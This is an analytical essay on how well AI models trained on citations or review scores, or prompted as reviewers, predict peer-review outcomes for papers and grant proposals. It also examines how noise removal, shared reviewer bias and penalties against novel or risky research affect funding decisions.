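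Results on balanced test sets need to be adjusted for the actual acceptance rate before a funder can use them. ICLR accepts about 30 percent of papers, so random "Accept" predictions would be right about 30 percent of the time and random "Reject" predictions about 70 percent. At this acceptance rate, PaperScorer's "Accept" predictions are right 47 percent of the time and its "Reject" predictions 82 percent. Rejecting every paper it marks "Reject" would still discard many that the conference accepted.

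### Learning from citations

Scientific Judge, first released in March 2026, is trained on citations instead of review scores. Tong, Li and colleagues (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, 2026) started with 2.1 million papers from the preprint server arXiv and paired those from the same subfield and a similar date. They kept a pair only if one paper had at least eight more citations than the other and that difference was at least 30 percent of the higher count. This gave about 700,000 pairs in the first version and 720,341 in the revised one.

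The model reads both titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper will have more citations. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In one example it favoured a paper on a training algorithm over one on generating training data, and its written explanation was that algorithms stay useful for longer. Tong and colleagues also use the model to provide the reward for training an idea generator, Scientific Thinker.

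Each test pair appears twice, in both orders, and an answer counts only if it is right both times, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. The best version of Scientific Judge scored 82.7 percent, up from 69.7 percent before training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with no such training, scored 81.6 percent, a difference that could be luck on a test of 1,000 pairs. On papers from 2025, after the training period, Scientific Judge scored 83.1 percent, which is good evidence that it had not simply memorized citation counts. It scored lower on biology papers, at 70.6 percent.

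Citation labels have advantages over review scores. They reflect the choices of many later researchers instead of three or four reviewers, and they exist for millions of papers in many fields. They also seem easier to predict. Given two ICLR papers, Hoepner and colleagues' model picked the more cited one 64.8 percent of the time and the one with the higher review score 59.4 percent of the time. The two labels measure largely different things, since their correlation among accepted papers was only 0.09 to 0.19, depending on the conference.

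Citations take years to accumulate, and they are missing for much of the work that reviewers rejected. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* found citation records for 77 percent of ICLR submissions, and those without records were mostly rejected papers that their authors never posted elsewhere. A model trained on citations therefore learns little about such papers.

Like review scores, citations can favour well-known authors and popular topics and undervalue work that is slow to gain recognition. Tong and colleagues tested for author and topic effects with 541 pairs of papers by the same author and 245 pairs on closely related topics. Training still improved accuracy on these pairs by 8 to 12 points, so the model had learned more than to recognize famous authors or fashionable fields, but this does not show that it had learned to recognize merit.

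### Prompted reviewers on UK grant applications

The best public evidence on grants is Thelwall and colleagues' study of 2,267 UKRI applications. The applications came from four open calls in 2023, two run by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and two by the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC). The models ran inside a secure system with no internet access. They were all open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters.

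The researchers asked for each score several times because a language model's answers vary. If it answers 4 four times and 5 once, the average of 4.2 suggests the application is slightly better than a 4. They wrote a long and a short set of instructions and combined each with five wordings of the request, which gave up to ten scores per application. For Gemma 3 27B, the best model, averaging ten scores instead of five raised the rank correlation with the reviewers' average from 0.24 to 0.26. The two models designed to reason before answering did worse.

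The table shows how well Gemma's averaged score agreed with individual experts, and how well those experts agreed with each other. All figures are rank correlations.

| Call | Applications | Model and reviewer | Two reviewers | Model and panel member | Two panel members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC 1 | 524 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| EPSRC 2 | 709 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| ESRC 1 | 282 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
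| ESRC 2 | 752 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Mean | | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The model agrees with single reviewers less than they agree with each other, with a correlation of 0.19 compared with 0.24. Its correlation with the reviewers' average score is higher, at 0.26, but this can't be fairly compared with the 0.24 because an average contains less noise than a single score. If reviewers correlate at 0.24 with each other, one reviewer should have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of three others, which is also higher than the model's 0.26.

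The gap is much wider for panel members, whose agreement with the model is 0.14 and with each other 0.38. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that panel members agree more because they use the scale more consistently. Another likely reason is that they had all read the same reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, while the model was given neither. So the 0.38 probably overstates how far panel members would agree independently. The panel also scored only shortlisted applications, which makes agreement harder both among panel members and with the model.

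Thelwall and colleagues also report that, given two applications, picking the one with the higher Gemma score would agree with the reviewers' average scores 57 to 61 percent of the time. They conclude that such models are too weak to replace the final panel but might help to identify the weakest proposals or replace one of the first reviewers. The suggestion to replace a reviewer seems premature, since the study did not test whether adding the model's score to the remaining reviewers' scores would improve decisions.

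The models were asked to assess the team, ethics and costs, but the two sections they saw covered only the project's vision and approach. Sandström and Thelwall (2026) found similar results in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, which tested open-weight models on 142 Swedish medical fellowship proposals from 1994. The average correlation with expert scores was 0.22. The highest, 0.33, came from Gemma 3 27B when it read only titles and summaries, and its correlation fell to 0.24 when it read the full texts. Giving the UK models the missing sections might therefore not have helped much.

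### Results with stronger models

No published study has repeated the UK test with the strongest models of 2026. The closest is *FundingClaw* (2026), in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored proposals for China's main science funder on a six-part scale. On most parts, its average scores were close to those given by experienced applicants and reviewers. But AI systems wrote the proposals, and similar averages do not show that the model and the experts would rank real applications in the same order.

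Conference papers offer better evidence, because they are public. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 504 ICLR 2026 papers. The model had a 71 percent chance of scoring a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one. Konan and colleagues obtained the same figure for this model on their own sample of ICLR papers, and 74 percent for PaperScorer. So a strong prompted model comes close to a trained predictor at ranking papers. It is much worse at setting the cutoff for acceptance. In Konan and colleagues' test, Sonnet 4.6 accepted only 27 percent of papers when half had been accepted, and GPT-5.5 accepted between 10 and 74 percent depending on the set-up. A funder using a prompted model would need to set the cutoff from its own past decisions.

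Other tests give less consistent results. In a sample of 60 ICLR 2026 papers, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found a correlation of 0.26 between GPT-5.1's scores and those of individual human reviewers, and 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The human reviewers' scores had a correlation of only 0.14 with each other, so GPT-5.1 may have predicted a reviewer's score at least as well as another reviewer would, though the sample is small. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other, so the models evidently share some scoring tendency that human reviewers don't, and averaging their scores would not remove it.

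How closely predicted scores match reviewers' scores can depend heavily on the model. On 50 ICLR papers, *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found a correlation of 0.62 with average human scores for one model and about zero for another. The correlation can also vary by venue. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compared scores inferred from the text of AI-written and human reviews, and one system's correlation was 0.36 at NeurIPS 2024 but 0.17 at ICML 2025, a similar conference. A funder therefore can't assume that a published correlation will hold for its own model and applications.

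### Why reported accuracy can be too high

Some tests are easy because they leave out the difficult cases. Scientific Judge picked the paper with the higher ICLR rating 88.5 percent of the time, far above the 59 percent that Hoepner and colleagues reported. But Tong and colleagues drew their pairs from the top and bottom tenth of papers each year, after removing those on which reviewers disagreed most or were least confident. The median gap between paired papers was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.50 between a prompted reviewer and human scores, but its test set contained only low-scoring rejections and high-scoring acceptances. Both results are therefore weak evidence of how well models can choose among good proposals.

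The measure can also make a model look better than it is. *Style over Substance?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer than a human reviewer to the average of the other reviewers' scores, with an alignment of 0.88 compared with 0.84, where 1 would mean identical scores. But a model that gave every paper the same average score could do about as well, even though it could not tell papers apart, because its scores would have none of a single reviewer's noise. Such a model would reach roughly 0.89 if each paper had four reviewers and their scores had a correlation of 0.18, the figure that *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports for ICLR 2026 as a whole.

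Leakage is a more serious problem. It occurs when the input contains a clue to the label that would not be available in real use. Konan and colleagues found earlier datasets that combined final published versions of accepted papers with anonymous versions of rejected ones. A model can do well on such data by using the authors' names or the formatting. Konan and colleagues removed these clues from their own data, but their ICLR papers are still the versions that authors revised after reading the reviews, so PaperScorer predicts decisions from documents that did not exist when the reviewers first scored the work.

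Konan and colleagues also report 77.5 percent accuracy on a wider set of machine-learning papers, but this figure is harder to trust. They had no list of rejected papers for most conferences, so they counted a paper as rejected if it used the conference's template but did not appear in its proceedings. Some of these papers may never have been submitted. Many of the accepted papers were versions that authors had uploaded after review, and improvements made by then could help the model identify them as accepted.

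Public reviews create a different risk for prompted models, which may have been trained on the reviews or decisions. GPT-5.5's training data extends to December 2025, well after ICLR announced its 2025 decisions. When Konan and colleagues asked it what it remembered, it recognized many of the papers, but the decisions it reported were no more accurate than chance after they corrected for its tendency to answer "Accept". Its predictions were also no more accurate for papers it recognized than for the others. So memory probably does not explain its results, although this evidence covers only one model and one set of papers. *SoundnessBench* (2026) reduces the risk by testing models whose training data ends before September 2025 on ICLR 2026 submissions, but acknowledges that no benchmark made from public papers can rule it out.

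Testing on the same conference that supplied the training data hides how poorly predictors transfer. The accuracy of the PaperScorer version trained on the wider set of papers fell from 77.5 to 60.7 percent when Konan and colleagues tested it on ICLR, about the same as the simple model based on length and other counts. Hoepner and colleagues' predictor was correct about 59 percent of the time within ICLR but only 51 percent, close to chance, when they trained and tested it on a mixture of conferences. If a predictor transfers this badly between machine-learning conferences, its accuracy there is very weak evidence of how well it would do on grant applications in medicine or history.

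PaperScorer's accuracy also dropped sharply between 2025 and 2026 papers, and versions trained only on papers up to 2025 did poorly on those from 2026. Konan and colleagues responded by adding 2026 papers to the training data. That is reasonable for studying how much of a decision a paper's content can explain. But the resulting 68 percent comes from a model that had already learned from the same year's decisions, and a funder has no decisions from the current round to train on.

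## What a model keeps and loses when it learns from reviewers' scores

One can write the score that reviewer *j* gives proposal *i* as a sum of three parts:

score = *m*(*i*) + *b*(*i*) + *e*(*i*, *j*)

Here *m* is the proposal's merit. The shared bias, *b*, is the average error that the whole pool of reviewers would make on this proposal. The noise, *e*, is the rest of an individual reviewer's error, which averages to zero over the pool. The consensus score, *c*, is therefore *m* + *b*. Cortes and Lawrence combine *m* and *b* in one term in their additive model of NeurIPS scores. Scores alone cannot separate the two, because adding a point to *m* and subtracting one from *b* leaves every score unchanged.

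A bias shared by only some reviewers still ends up in *b*. If half the reviewers take a point off qualitative research and the other half do not, *b* is −0.5 for every qualitative proposal.

### Why training removes noise and keeps bias

Suppose developers train a model to minimize squared error, and the model predicts *p* for a proposal. A reviewer's score differs from the prediction by (*c* − *p*) + *e*. Squaring this gives (*c* − *p*)² + 2(*c* − *p*)*e* + *e*². Over many reviewers *e* averages to zero, so the middle term disappears and the last term becomes the variance of the noise:

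average squared error = (*c* − *p*)² + noise variance

The model cannot change the noise variance, so it can only reduce the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *c*. Merit affects the result only through the consensus score.

Proposal D in the earlier example had a merit of 6, but its reviewers gave it 2, 1 and 3. If the model predicts 2, the squared errors are 0, 1 and 1, a total of 2. If it predicts the true merit, they are 16, 25 and 9, a total of 50. Training reduces this total, so it pushes the model's prediction toward 2 and away from the true merit of 6.

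The model learns from thousands of proposals with a few reviews each. No real proposal has a very large pool of reviewers, but the noise in individual reviews cancels out across similar proposals. The model therefore learns the average consensus score of proposals that look similar in its input.

Other losses change this only slightly. A model that minimizes absolute error learns the reviewers' median score instead of their mean, and one trained with the preference loss learns which of two works reviewers would tend to prefer. Neither loss adds information about merit beyond what the reviewers supplied.

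### When a model of a judge beats the judge

Removing noise can still be very useful. The best argument for imitating experts is a decades-old finding from psychology that a simple formula fitted to a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person.

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients. Each had rated 861 patients from their results on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the questionnaire's 11 scores to predict the ratings as closely as possible. He used the patients' actual diagnoses only to test these formulas. Of the 29 formulas, 86 percent were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. When Goldberg fitted the formulas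 to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72 percent were still more accurate. He attributes this to boredom, fatigue and distraction, which lead people to judge the same case differently on different days, whereas a formula always gives it the same score.

The formula also loses something, because it ignores any valid insight that a weighted sum can't express. Goldberg shows that the formula wins when:

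*GR*(1 − *S*) > *C* √(1 − *R*²) √(1 − *S*²)

*S* is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the formula fitted to them, and *R* is the correlation between the true outcomes and the best possible formula. *G* is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. *C* measures how far the judge's departures from the formula are correct. For the psychologists, *S* averaged 0.77, *R* 0.46, *G* 0.68 and *C* 0.08. With these values, the left side, the gain from consistency, is 0.072, and the right side, the loss of insight, is 0.045. The net gain is only 0.027 because the lost insight offsets much of the gain from consistency.

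*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) presents five such comparisons, including Goldberg's. The figures are correlations with the true outcome. The formulas in the last two columns did not use the judges' weights. The random weights had the right sign but an arbitrary size.

| Task | Judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
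| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of admitted graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Artificial values given to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The models beat the judges every time, but random weights did about as well and equal weights did better. So the models probably succeeded because they added up the inputs consistently, not because they had captured any special expertise. The graduate admissions case is the most like a funding decision, although the committee's figure of 0.19 rests on only 23 students.

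Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing and coding the relevant information and bad at combining it. In one study that Dawes describes, doctors' overall ratings of the severity of Hodgkin's disease did not predict patients' survival, but a formula combining the features the doctors had coded from biopsies did. The need for people to choose and code the information limits how far the result carries over to research proposals. In the five comparisons, the information was already a short list of numbers. A proposal is a long text, and the hard part is working out whether its method would succeed. A model that reads the text has to choose and code the relevant information, which people do well, in addition to combining it.

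Later evidence also suggests that the gain is small when the judges are experts. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies covering 52 judgment tasks. Replacing judges with models of them raised the correlation between judgments and outcomes by 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.10. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but a funder replacing expert reviewers should not count on a gain above 0.03. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, likewise concludes that such models improve judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions.

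The advantage also disappears with enough judges. The average rating of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnosis, and a formula fitted to that average had a correlation of 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, leaving little for the formula to remove. A trained predictor may improve on the three or four reviewers that a proposal usually gets, but these results give no reason to expect it to beat a large panel.

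Imitation also doesn't help with errors that judges share. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's 1965 warning that if judges have common misconceptions about what a piece of information is worth, a model of them will weight it wrongly too.

Research on modern AI systems has found the same strength and limit. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict the next move in chess games between players rated no higher than 1000. It played at a rating of about 1500 when it nearly always chose the move it predicted as most likely. This works like a majority vote among the players, in which the others outvote one player's blunder. When the model chose moves in proportion to their predicted probability, it reproduced the blunders too and did not surpass the players. A version trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them either, and Zhang and colleagues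 attribute such failures to a lack of diversity in the games.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained a language model on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom was right about 20 percent of facts. The model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. But the experts' errors were independent by design, and Abreu and colleagues note that real people often share misconceptions, so a majority vote won't reliably remove them.

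### Two proposals of equal merit

Suppose two proposals have equal merit, but reviewers take half a point off one of them because it is novel. This penalty is hypothetical, and the example doesn't address whether reviewers really penalize novelty. Three reviewers score each proposal, and the noise in each reviewer's score has a standard deviation of 1.2 points. That is close to the value for NeurIPS in 2014, where leniency and personal opinion together had a variance of 1.51, or a standard deviation of about 1.23.

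The difference between the two averages has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2 × √(2/3), or 0.98. The novel proposal is therefore 0.51 standard deviations behind on average, and with normally distributed noise it ranks first about 30 percent of the time. A fair process would rank it first 50 percent of the time. Its chance falls to 18 percent with ten reviewers per proposal and to 5 percent with thirty. With a model that returns the exact consensus score, the novel proposal never ranks first.

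Noise protects undervalued work only by chance, and it also harms good work. If the novel proposal were a full point better on merit, its consensus score would be only half a point higher because of the bias. Three reviewers would choose it 70 percent of the time, while the noise-free model would always choose it. Removing noise helps the novel proposal when its advantage in merit is larger than the bias, and hurts it when the advantage is smaller.

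The overall effect therefore depends on how much proposals differ in merit. Suppose each proposal's merit is drawn from the same normal distribution, and the novel one still loses half a point.

| Standard deviation of merit | Novel proposal wins with three reviewers | Novel proposal wins with a noise-free model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal merit) | 30% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 32% | 12% |
| 1.13 | 39% | 38% |

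The last row uses the spread that Cortes and Lawrence estimated for the part of the scores that NeurIPS reviewers share. When proposals differ that much, removing the noise barely affects novel work, and the average merit of the winners rises. When proposals are close in merit, as they often are near a funding line, novel work loses most of its chances. The winners' average merit still rises in the second row, and falls only when the standard deviation of merit is below about 0.2. So a funder could switch to a noise-free model, see better results on average, and still exclude good novel work. This is why Cortes and Lawrence prefer inconsistent errors to consistent ones.

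Noise in reviewers' decisions also produces information, because when reviewers happen to fund a kind of proposal they usually reject, the funder finds out how it performs. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) models this effect formally and studies it in the screening of job applicants. Algorithms can remove a human bias from their training data only if the past human decisions were noisy enough. Otherwise they reproduce the bias or make it worse. But an algorithm can learn from these accidental experiments only if it has their results. A predictor fitted only to review scores lacks those results, and a funder that relies on it will run fewer such experiments.

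### How closely a perfect model would agree with a reviewer

Reviewers' noise also limits how well any model can appear to perform. Let *r* be the reliability of a single reviewer, which here is the variance of *c* divided by the variance of the scores. If reviewers' noise is independent, *r* is also the correlation between two reviewers. The correlation between a single score and the consensus score is:

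variance of *c* / (SD of *c* × SD of score) = SD of *c* / SD of score = √*r*

In the UK grant applications that Thelwall and colleagues studied, two reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.24. Even a model that predicted every application's consensus score exactly would therefore have a correlation of only √0.24, or 0.49, with one reviewer's scores.

The same reasoning gives a way to correct a real model's result:

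correlation with one reviewer = correlation with consensus × √*r*

Gemma's correlation of 0.19 with one reviewer implies a correlation of 0.19 / 0.49, or about 0.39, with the consensus. Separate calculations for the four funding calls give values from 0.36 to 0.40. Gemma's correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average provides a rough check. If each average contained three scores, the averages would have a correlation of 0.70 with the consensus, which would imply 0.26 / 0.70, or 0.37, for Gemma.

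Sandström and Thelwall are therefore right that a weak correlation with reviewers is not in itself evidence of a bad model. But even after the correction, Gemma does worse than a single UK reviewer, whose scores have a correlation of 0.49 with the consensus. Gemma might still be useful alongside reviewers. The average of two reviewers' scores has a correlation of 0.62. Adding a third reviewer raises this to 0.70, while adding Gemma instead, with the best possible weight, would raise it to 0.67. By this estimate, Gemma provides about three-fifths of the benefit of a third reviewer.

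These calculations assume that each reviewer's noise is unrelated to other reviewers' noise and to the model's errors, and that all reviewers are equally reliable. They also apply formulas for ordinary correlations to rank correlations, which should be roughly right. The limit differs between institutions. In a 2014 blog post on the first NeurIPS experiment, Price found that the results fit reviewer noise of anywhere from one to four times the spread between papers. Those two values correspond to limits of 0.71 and 0.24, so a funder needs an estimate from its own reviewers.

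### Why agreement with reviewers does not show validity

The corrected figure of 0.39 measures how well the model predicts the consensus, which includes the shared bias. Suppose that merit and shared bias are unrelated and that bias accounts for 15 percent of the variance in consensus scores. A model that predicted the bias perfectly but merit not at all would have a correlation of √0.15, or 0.39, with the consensus. Its correlation with one reviewer would be 0.19, the same as Gemma's. If bias accounted for 24 percent of the variance, such a model would agree with reviewers as well as they agree with each other. There is no reason to think that Gemma has learned only the bias, but its agreement with reviewers can't rule that out.

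Removing noise from reviewers' scores strengthens their correlation with merit, whether that correlation is positive or negative. If one reviewer's scores have a correlation of 0.10 with merit, the exact consensus scores have a correlation of 0.10 / 0.49, or about 0.20. But if reviewers in some field systematically prefer the worse work, and their scores have a correlation of −0.10 with merit, the consensus will have a correlation of about −0.20. A funder needs evidence about merit from some other source to tell which case applies.

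Consistency between runs is even weaker evidence. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that scores from AIPR, a tool that assesses manuscripts, varied by 0.7 points between identical runs, compared with 2.8 points for a simple prompt. The paper argues that reliability matters more for this task than a more intelligent model. Stable scores are useful because an applicant's result shouldn't change from one run to the next, but a prompted reviewer also has biases that are just as stable.

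Averaging more runs removes only the variation between runs. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) shows this outside peer review, with language models that vote on behalf of individual people. Anthropic's Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99 percent of voters, and five runs were no more accurate than one for the group the models represented worst. If the errors in each run had been independent, a majority vote over many runs would have removed nearly all of them.

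### What a predicted average leaves out

If three reviewers give one proposal 4, 4 and 4 and another 6, 5 and 1, both average 4. A panel that saw the scores would probably discuss the second proposal. The reviewer who gave the 1 may have found a fatal flaw or dislike an approach that the other two consider exciting. A model that predicts only the average gives the panel no reason to treat the two proposals differently.

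The average score can hide a serious problem even when the model predicts that average perfectly. In the earlier example, only one reviewer in four notices an error in a proof. If the scores were 1, 6, 6 and 6, they would average 4.75, and a model trained on such averages would learn to rate papers with this kind of flaw above sound papers that every reviewer gives a 4. A human panel could read the critical review and check the proof.

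Developers can avoid this loss by training a model to predict the probability of each possible score. For the second proposal, it might give a high probability to 5 and 6 and a smaller one to 1. Developers already have the individual scores needed for this training. The predictions would still not explain why reviewers disagree or separate useful differences of opinion from carelessness, but they could show a funder which proposals need more human attention.

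Asking a prompted model the same question repeatedly is a poor way to estimate how much reviewers would disagree. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that the variation in its answers indicates how certain the model is about a score, but a model can easily be certain about a proposal that would divide reviewers. Its answers may also vary very little, as Claude's near-identical votes show.

### Why predictions for unfamiliar work move towards the average

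A model that minimizes squared error should make cautious predictions when the text tells it little. In a simple case, the best prediction is:

prediction = average score + *k* × (score suggested by the text − average score)

The value of *k* is near 1 when the text predicts the consensus score well and near 0 when it predicts it poorly. Suppose the average score is 4 and the texts of two proposals both suggest a 6. The model predicts 5.6 for the one in a familiar area, where *k* is 0.8, and 4.4 for the one unlike anything in the training data, where *k* is 0.2. A funder that supports everything predicted to score above 5 will fund only the familiar proposal.

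This caution keeps the average error low, but a funder who picks the highest predictions will rarely choose unfamiliar work, because the model predicts a high score only when it is confident. The same caution protects unfamiliar work if the funder uses the model only to remove the lowest predictions. For example, if the text of both proposals suggests a 2, the model predicts 2.4 for the familiar one and 3.6 for the unfamiliar one, so a cutoff at 3 removes only the familiar one.

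Compressing scores does harm when a model compresses them more for unfamiliar work than for familiar work. If the compression is equal for all proposals, the ranking stays the same. AIPR's scores cluster near the level a paper needs for acceptance, and *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* defends this as a feature. All the papers in AIPR's bottom fifth had been rejected, so the tool could still identify weak papers despite the compression.

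Some evidence suggests that neural networks behave this way. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions often move towards a constant. That constant is often close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input, which is the average score if the network was trained to minimize squared error. This contradicts a common belief that networks make erratic and overconfident predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

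Shrinkage towards the average is only a tendency, however, and a model can also score work low because it is unfamiliar. All three models at "la Caixa" assigned the bottom class to the unusual proposal that later won a grant, whereas shrinkage would have kept it out of that class.

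## Bias against novel research in reviewers and in models

In the earlier example of two equally good proposals, a half-point penalty for novelty was enough to stop a noise-free model from ever choosing the novel one. Whether real reviewers penalize novelty depends partly on how researchers measure it, since the same work can be novel by one measure and ordinary by another.

### Measures of novelty

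A common measure looks for unusual combinations in a paper's reference list. For each pair of journals that the paper cites, researchers count how often papers from the same year cite both. They compare this count with the results of shuffling citations at random:

*z* = (actual count − average shuffled count) / standard deviation of shuffled counts

Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, measure a paper's novelty by its most unusual combinations of cited journals (the tenth percentile of its *z*-scores) and its conventionality by its typical ones (the median). If papers cite two journals together 20 times, and shuffling the citations gives an average of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, then *z* is −3 and the combination is unusual. A paper can be both novel and conventional if most of its combinations are common and a few are unusual.

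Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, applied a similar idea to grant proposals. A librarian gave each proposal keywords from the standard list for medical research, about 12 on average. The researchers based each proposal's novelty score on the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Other measures use the text itself. *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025), for example, measures how far a paper's meaning is from that of earlier work.

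Disruption measures whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it was built on. Suppose *a* later papers cite the paper but none of its references, *b* cite both the paper and some of its references, and *c* cite only its references. Then:

disruption = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

The result runs from −1, for work that consolidates an existing line of research, to 1, for work that replaces it. Calculating it requires years of citations, so a funder cannot use it to assess a proposal.

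A study could conclude that science is becoming more novel or less novel, depending on which of these measures it uses. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) found that, among 41 million journal articles, those with unusual combinations tended to be less disruptive. Between 1965 and 2020, the share of papers with unusual combinations rose from nearly 20 percent to over 50 percent, while the share of disruptive papers fell from nearly 50 percent to under 20 percent.

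Expert ratings can replace keyword or citation counts as a measure of novelty, but they are hard to separate from the experts' overall opinion of a paper. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) took 100 ICLR papers that reviewers had rated high on technical novelty and 100 that they had rated low. The conference accepted 88 of the first group and rejected 99 of the second. Reviewers may have rewarded novelty, or they may have called papers novel because they liked them. In the second case, the ratings would hide a bias against novelty, because reviewers would not rate novel work as novel if they disliked it.

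### Grant reviewers and new ideas

Boudreau and colleagues ran their experiment at a US medical school that was offering seed grants for research on endocrine disease. They recruited 142 researchers from inside and outside that field and gave each one 15 of the 150 proposals, chosen at random. The reviewers gave 2,130 scores in total, each from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written the proposals.

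The most novel proposals received the lowest scores. Boudreau and colleagues controlled for the topic, the applicant's record and features such as length, and estimated that going from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by 2.67 points, about one standard deviation of all the scores (2.6). A straight line fits the pattern poorly, because scores rose with novelty among the less novel proposals and the overall decline came mainly from the most novel fifth.

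Scores for novel proposals were no more spread out than scores for others. The penalty therefore looks like a bias that reviewers share, unless the novel proposals were worse. *Choose Your Moments* explains conservative funding differently, arguing that novel ideas rarely get consistently high ratings, so a funder that ranks proposals by average score will tend to reject them. That would require reviewers to disagree more about novel work, and neither Boudreau and colleagues nor Teplitskiy and colleagues found that they did.

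The size of the penalty is uncertain. Boudreau and colleagues had the applicant data they needed for only 689 of the scores. At about 14 reviewers per proposal, these scores cover only around 50 proposals, and everyone who reviewed a given proposal was scoring the same level of novelty. The experiment assigned reviewers at random but did not randomize novelty, so something else about the most novel proposals could explain their low scores. The random assignment does give good evidence for another finding, that reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than those whose work was furthest away. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because close experts notice more problems.

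### Negative information and risk

Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested whether reviewers respond more to criticism than to praise. In two medical grant competitions, 369 reviewers scored 97 proposals. The experimenters then showed most of them a made-up range of scores, presented as coming from other reviewers, and let them revise their own. Compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores reduced theirs by 0.76 points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. Reviewers who saw lower scores also focused more on the proposal itself in their explanations, especially its weaknesses.

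This comparison is not entirely fair, because reviewers who had given very high scores could only see lower ones, and those who had given very low scores could only see higher ones. Reviewers with middling scores could see either, and their scores fell by 0.63 after they saw lower ones and rose by 0.56 after they saw higher ones. The gap was larger in analyses that compared reviewers with the same original score, or the same reviewer on different proposals, but the estimates for this group are too imprecise to show clearly that lower scores have more effect than higher ones. The study also did not measure novelty, so it bears on novel work only if such work has more visible weaknesses, which seems likely but is an assumption.

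Averaging reviewers' scores also favors proposals that nobody dislikes over ones that most reviewers love, because one low score can outweigh two high ones. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out that funding cutoffs are often close to the best possible score. If the cutoff is 8 out of 10, a proposal with scores of 9, 9 and 3 averages 7 and fails. Raising both 9s to 10 would bring the average to 7.7, which is still below the cutoff.

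In another experiment, Gallo and Schmaling had 605 reviewers score an imaginary proposal based on mock comments from its main reviewers (*Assessment of Grant Peer Reviewers' Tolerance for Risk in Research Proposals*). Each saw a control version and one with added risk. The odds of a worse score were 15 times higher when the applicant had little experience of leading research, 22 times higher when the project lacked pilot studies, and 36 times higher with both problems. These estimates are very imprecise (the first could be from 3 to 66), but the effect is clearly large. The journal version, *Peer review* (2022), reports that risks predicted scores more strongly than strengths did. Reviewers with more adventurous personalities were no more forgiving.

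This is good evidence that reviewers dislike risk but weaker evidence of bias, since a missing pilot study is a reasonable concern and the added risks came with no added promise.

### Risk and novelty at renewal

*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) studied real decisions on a much larger scale, using 103,164 funding cycles of the main NIH project grant and similar grants from 1980 to 2015. The outcome was whether the grant was renewed after each cycle, which happened about 45 percent of the time. The analysis used four measures of risk and controlled for the investigator, the institution and the type of grant.

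| Measure of risk | What counts as risky | Difference in renewal rate, riskiest tenth minus safest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Some papers become big successes and others fail | −9.5 points |
| Disruption | Later researchers cite the work instead of its predecessors | −11.1 points |
| Pivoting | The investigator moves away from earlier topics | −6.9 points |
| Standing out | The work differs from what others in the field study | −4.0 points |

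Azoulay and Greenblatt found that grants with more novel publications were more likely to be renewed, and that this increase was about as large as the decrease for risky grants. They measured novelty by the share of keyword pairs in a grant's publications that had first appeared in the medical literature within the previous three years. Novelty and risk are therefore different, and evidence that reviewers penalize one does not show that they penalize the other.

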